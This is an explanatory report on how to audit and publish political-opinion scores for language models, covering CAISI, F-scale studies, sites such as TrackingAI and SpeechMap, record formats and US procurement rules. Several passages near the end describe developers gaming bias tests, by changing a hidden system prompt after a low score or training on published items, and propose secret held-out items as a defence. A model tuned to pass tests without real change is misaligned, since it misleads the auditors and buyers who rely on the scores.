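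CAISI calls this result a measure of censorship, but agreeing with a talking point is different from refusing to answer. The test also covers only one government's narratives, so it can't show how often American models repeat the US government's.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its evaluation. It is part of NIST, which belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the DeepSeek announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to have others check the questions and scoring, and to give more weight to findings that independent researchers reproduce. The studies by Liu, Yu and colleagues and by Quelle and colleagues support the broader conclusion that some Chinese models treat China-related content differently, but neither reproduces CAISI's narrative scores.

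The results may also be out of date for newer models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports capability and cost but no narrative score.

### Democratic and authoritarian leanings

A left-right score can miss attitudes to how governments gain and use power, since a model's answers can favour higher taxes and still approve of an authoritarian ruler. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured these attitudes in eight models, in English and Mandarin. The four open-weight models were Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B and Ministral 8B.

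They first used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. The models rated its 30 statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In English, every model averaged below the midpoint of 3.5. All eight scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score, 3.86 in Mandarin.

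Agreement with an F-scale statement always counts as authoritarian, so a stronger tendency to agree in Mandarin would produce the same increase.

The second test had 39 questions about each of 197 national leaders, including whether the model approved of the leader and whether the leader could get things done. Average scores run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable).

| Model | English: authoritarian leaders | English: democratic leaders | Mandarin: authoritarian leaders | Mandarin: democratic leaders |
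|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

All four open-weight models preferred democratic leaders in both languages, but less strongly in Mandarin. In Mandarin, Ministral 8B mainly rated both groups of leaders much more favourably. Among the closed models, the gap narrowed for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and widened slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta. The Chinese models followed the same pattern as the American and French open-weight ones, so the shift is not specific to Chinese developers.

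Finally, the researchers asked for role models from 222 nationalities without mentioning politics. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and a judge model classified 36% of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the percentages were 45% and 42%. The answers included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

The models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous or historically important person. When the researchers added a definition that emphasised positive social behaviour, three models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. A country's history also limits which politicians the models can choose. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67% of the political figures the models named were authoritarian.

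## How should the results be published so that models can be compared?

An audit of 30 models under the plan described earlier would collect 487,200 survey answers. If the auditors published only a table with one score per model, nobody could check the scores or safely compare them with other results.

AI test reports often leave out the details that such checks need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing in 96.5% of cases. Such details can affect scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same knowledge test because the testers used different software.

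### What existing sites show and hide

TrackingAI, a site by the television producer Maxim Lott, has given chatbots the Political Compass Test repeatedly since 2023. As Lott explains in *About TrackingAI*, visitors can read each model's answers to every statement, search old answers and follow the scores over time. However, when a model refuses a question, the site may use its most recent earlier answer in the plotted score. Lott explained on an older version of the site that he asked a refused question ten times before reusing an answer. A model that answered in March and has refused since April could therefore keep its March position. The site labels reused answers and counts refusals, but someone who looks only at the chart won't see this information.

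Felix Krause's LLM Political Bias Watcher gives models the same test in 15 languages. It records the code version used for each run, and Krause lists the project's weaknesses, including an AI-generated Chinese translation. But he sets the temperature to 0, so the site shows only each model's most likely answer, not how much its answers would vary at a higher temperature. The software also retries up to four times when a reply doesn't fit the required format, and Krause doesn't mention refusals in his description of the method.

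When a summary hides how much a model's answers vary, publishing every answer can partly make up for it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* asked seven chatbots each question three times and scored the most common answer, but readers can still see from its published data how much the answers varied. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social media company Gab, gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of 80 questions.

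The spread is easier to see on Trakkr's *Political bias in AI*, a company's site with about 4,400 answers from six models in June 2026. It plots each model as a cloud of results from many runs and has a page for each question. But it also ranks the models by distance from the centre, without intervals. Gemini is first at 0.00 and DeepSeek second at −0.03, while Llama and Claude are third and fourth, both at −0.06. Its headline is that four of the six models lean left of centre, but the table labels three of those four "Center".

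Small differences also decide rankings on SpeechMap, a volunteer project that measures whether models will help with controversial speech. Mistral Large 3 took first place from Grok 4 by scoring 98.1% to Grok 4's 98%. All the data and code are open, so visitors can check individual replies. The project also ranks developers by a six-month moving average of their models' scores. This shows how a company's policy is changing, but it hides differences between the company's models, which matter more to someone choosing a model to download.

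Weval is a broader platform where contributors write tests with their own prompts and scoring rules. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, Weval combines these tests into composite leaderboards. Visitors have to open the individual tests to see what a composite score covers.

Another site publishes the public's judgements of models. In the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised replies from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. This is a good way to measure how slanted a reply looks to readers, but it doesn't show how many people share its position. A survey audit can show this by putting the public's answers to a question next to the model's.

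### One record for each answer

The auditor should publish every answer and everything needed to ask the question again. Batzner and colleagues provide a common format for AI test results, with one file for overall scores and an optional second file for individual prompts and replies. The example record below shows what the second file could hold for a political audit. The survey is real, but the other values are invented.

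| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number and audit version | 0214877, version 1.0 |
| Model and revision | Qwen3 32B, commit 4f7c19e |
| Host and software | Auditor's own server, vLLM |
| Precision | 16-bit |
| Chat template and system prompt | Developer's template, no system prompt |
| Reasoning and temperature | Off, 1.0 |
| Item | Legal immigration, American Trends Panel Wave 183, original wording |
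| Option order | Reversed (A = "decrease a lot", E = "increase a lot") |
| Asker cue | None |
| Language | English |
| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Raw reply | D |
| Coded stance | Increase, but not "a lot" |
| Refusal flag | No |
| Coding rule | Letter match, version 2 |
| Tester | Independent of the developer |
| Correction | None |

Leaving out a single field can reverse the meaning of an answer. In this record, D means a moderate increase in immigration, but in the survey's original order it would mean a moderate decrease.

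The raw reply and the coded stance need separate fields because coding rules can contain errors. An auditor who finds a mistake like the one in Kashif and colleagues' filter, which missed refusals with curly apostrophes, can then recode the saved replies without querying the models again.

Some values will be unknown for hosted models, such as the model's precision, which a host may not disclose. Batzner and colleagues mark such values as missing instead of assuming a default. For a base model, the record would hold the probability of each option instead of a reply. At 2 kilobytes per record, the whole audit would take up about 1 gigabyte, which is small enough to publish in full.

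### Making later changes visible

Readers also need to know that nobody has altered the records since publication. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) sets a good example. It gave seven open-weight models 5,600 pairs of prompts about international conflicts. The prompts in each pair were identical except that the attacking and attacked countries swapped places. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional countries and those without recent conflicts.

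The researchers pinned each model to an exact release of its weights, so the results still refer to those weights if the developer later uploads new ones under the same name. They also stored all replies and judgements in append-only records, where they could add entries but not change existing ones.

A manifest lists the SHA-256 hash of every file in these records. SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. Anyone who downloads the records can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the manifest to check whether any file has changed.

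A dishonest auditor could change a reply and then replace the manifest to match. Auditors can rule this out by depositing a copy of the manifest with an independent archive on the day of publication. Hashes also can't show that a model gave the recorded replies or that the auditor published every run. With open-weight models, however, anyone can download the pinned revision and repeat some of the questions. Individual replies may differ because of random sampling, but the share choosing each option should match within the margin of error.

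Abboud and colleagues also generated all their tables and charts directly from the records. A public site should do the same, so that readers can click on a number to see the answers it was calculated from.

### What a visitor should see first

Visitors should see results for individual issues before any overall score. A page on the minimum wage could show the table below, which uses Pew's 2021 figures and three invented models. The auditor asked each model 100 times, and the shares in favour leave out refusals and hedges.

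| Respondent | Favour $15 (95% interval) | Refused or hedged |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 62% | |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 87% | |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 28% | |
| Model P | 95% (89–98%) | 2% |
| Model Q | 70% (57–80%) | 40% |
| Model R | 64% (54–73%) | 0% |

A real page would also give the survey's margins of error. Model P clearly favours the increase more often than the other two. Models Q and R differ by 6 points, but the margin of error for that difference is about ±15 points. The page should therefore report "no clear difference" between them instead of ranking Q above R.

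The table has a refusal column because refusals can change what a score means. Abboud and colleagues scored unequal treatment from 0 to 15, and Qwen3.5-122B had the worst score of the seven models, at 4.96. Its score was 3.56 on scenario pairs where it refused neither version. gpt-oss-120b had the best score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions, which counts as equal treatment.

Refusal rates can also vary with the subject of the request. For *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for political material about different countries. Models refused 34% of requests for criticism involving countries that restrict speech and 14% of those involving permissive ones. The Board's interactive chart shows both rates for each model and lets readers view only one group of countries. An opinion audit could show refusals by issue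 in the same way.

A switch for the asker and the language would let visitors see how much these conditions change the results. It would work well on an overview page, where the average covers 100 items. On a page about one item, the switch should be unavailable until the auditor has collected 100 answers, because the eight answers planned for each asker have a margin of error of up to ±35 points.

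Every headline figure also needs its test conditions next to it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, describes a rerun of a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies. Without the newspaper's 30-word limit, the share was 62.0%. It fell to 34.0% without any of the newspaper's instructions on how to write, and to 15.8% when the rerun also left out questions on which one party largely rejected the position assigned to it. But under a stricter scoring method that also counted a preference for the left-leaning arguments, 72.6% of replies leaned left to some degree. These figures measure different things, so a site that showed only one would be misleading.

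Reuel and colleagues let readers trace a general result to the measurement behind it, and offer researchers and policy readers separate views of the results. In a political audit, readers could go from the overall score to the issue, the survey question, the conditions under which it was asked, and the raw answer.

### Adding models and survey waves

Adding a model to the site shouldn't change the scores of the models already there. The opinion alignment score meets this requirement because it depends only on one model's answers and the survey. A map fitted to the models themselves doesn't meet it, because adding a model could change the positions of all the others.

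Adding a model may still change the "no clear difference" labels. Going from 30 models to 31 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 465, which slightly widens the corrected margins. The site should therefore keep a dated copy of each release.

New survey results should be published alongside the old ones, not replace them. The share of Americans who called illegal immigration a very big problem fell from 48% at the start of 2025 to 36% in November. Suppose one version of a model gives that answer 40% of the time, and the next version 44%. If the first version is compared only with the earlier survey and the second only with the later one, the model goes from 8 points below the public to 8 points above it. Comparing both versions with both surveys shows that 12 points of this 16-point shift came from the public and 4 from the model.

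A new set of items needs a new version number and some items in common with the old set. The auditor can also give both sets to a few older models, which is easy with downloaded weights. The same approach works for replacing a judge model. SpeechMap, for example, relies on a commercial judge that its maintainers expect to lose eventually. Before the switch, the auditor can have both the old and new judges score the saved replies to measure how much the change affects the results.

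### When developers and users respond to the scores

Publishing scores can lead developers to change their models. After SpeechMap reported a drop in scores for Grok 4 Fast, its developer, xAI, changed the model's hidden system prompt and asked for a retest. The reasoning version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%. But if a developer changed only the system prompt for an open-weight model, people who ran the weights with their own system prompt wouldn't get the improvement.

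Developers could also train a model on the published items, so that its answers change on those items but not on similar questions. Their own bias tests don't remove this concern. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports 30% less bias in the company's GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. Brookings points out that outsiders can't tell whether developers' tests can be gamed, and calls for a shared standard that third parties can use.

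The usual defence against developers training a model for the test is to keep some questions secret, as Lott does for one of his IQ tests but not for the political ones. An auditor could publish 80 of the 100 items and keep 20 secret. If a new model version moved 15 points closer to the public on the published items but only 2 points on the secret ones, the developer may have trained it for the test. With only 20 secret items, a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

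Secret items make an audit less transparent, because only the auditor can check their wording and political balance. As a compromise, the auditor can publish a hash of the secret list before testing and the list itself after retiring the items, perhaps a year later. Readers can then confirm that the auditor didn't pick the items after seeing the answers. The auditor should add a long random string to the list before hashing it. Survey questions are public, so without the string someone could guess likely lists and check whether their hashes match.

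The auditor should run the secret items only on hardware they control, since a hosting company could save the questions. For the seven largest models in the example panel, that would mean renting expensive machines or leaving out the secret items.

The results could also help people find a model that agrees with them. An older version of TrackingAI suggested using the site this way, and Trakkr has a quiz that matches visitors with the closest model. Campaigners could also look for a model that writes one-sided text by default. The added risk is probably small because people can instruct a model to argue for a side, and in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, only models with such instructions had a detectable effect on people's views. Still, a matching quiz adds nothing to an audit's evidence, so it is reasonable to leave it out.

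Funding can raise doubts about any of these sites. Lott paid for TrackingAI himself, donations pay for SpeechMap's tests, and the company Klartext AI supports the Bias Watcher. Anthropic open-sourced its test of political even-handedness and used it to compare its Claude models with competitors' models. Others can rerun the test, but Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, decided what counts as even-handed.

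Independent auditors should name their funders and accept no money from developers whose models they test. They should also publish enough for critics to recalculate the scores. If a survey's terms forbid sharing the microdata, they should publish the percentages and the code that produced them.

### Registration, comments and corrections

Before testing begins, the auditor should publish a dated plan that lists the models, the items, the scoring formula, the rules for excluding answers and the threshold for a clear difference. Abboud and colleagues finalised their analysis plans before collecting the data for two parts of their study, the human ratings and a test that hid the countries' names from the judge models. The auditor can run other analyses later but should label them as additions.

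Auditors should let developers comment before publication, and two weeks is a reasonable period. Developers may notice that the audit used the wrong chat template or an outdated revision of the model. The auditor should fix such errors and publish the comments, but developers shouldn't be able to block a result. If a developer changes the model or its system prompt in response, the auditor should publish the retest as a new entry next to the old one.

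People will also find errors after publication. Batzner and colleagues never edit an accepted record. They issue an explicit correction or retraction instead, so people who cited the old figure can see what changed. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Evaluation Cards site, lets developers report a wrong or missing number in any record.

### Who would use the results

Developers could use the results to spot unintended changes between versions, and companies could check a model's positions before building a product on it. Researchers and journalists could look for sudden shifts in a model that many people use.

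US federal agencies have a legal reason to be interested in these results. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies must apply the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the two principles in May 2026. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

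Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model or its data. They can also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

These requirements don't apply to models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, but the agency should still check such a model against the two principles before using it. A public audit would be especially useful for these models because there may be no vendor to supply test results.

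The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, has since softened its own contract language. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised concerns about an earlier draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It drops a ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

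The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. Under the June draft, the government didn't have to reveal its benchmarks to contractors in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Public audits would give contractors and voters results to compare with those of any such tests.

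The clause is an interim policy, and GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment. As the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors don't have to pass on certain foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose training code and data are public along with their weights, but they do for open-weight models.

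An opinion audit can inform these purchases but can't show whether a model complies with the rules. The memorandum forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and survey answers don't show intent. A model can also match public opinion without being neutral. A federal buyer would learn more from how often the model writes balanced replies, what it refuses and how much its answers change depending on who asks.
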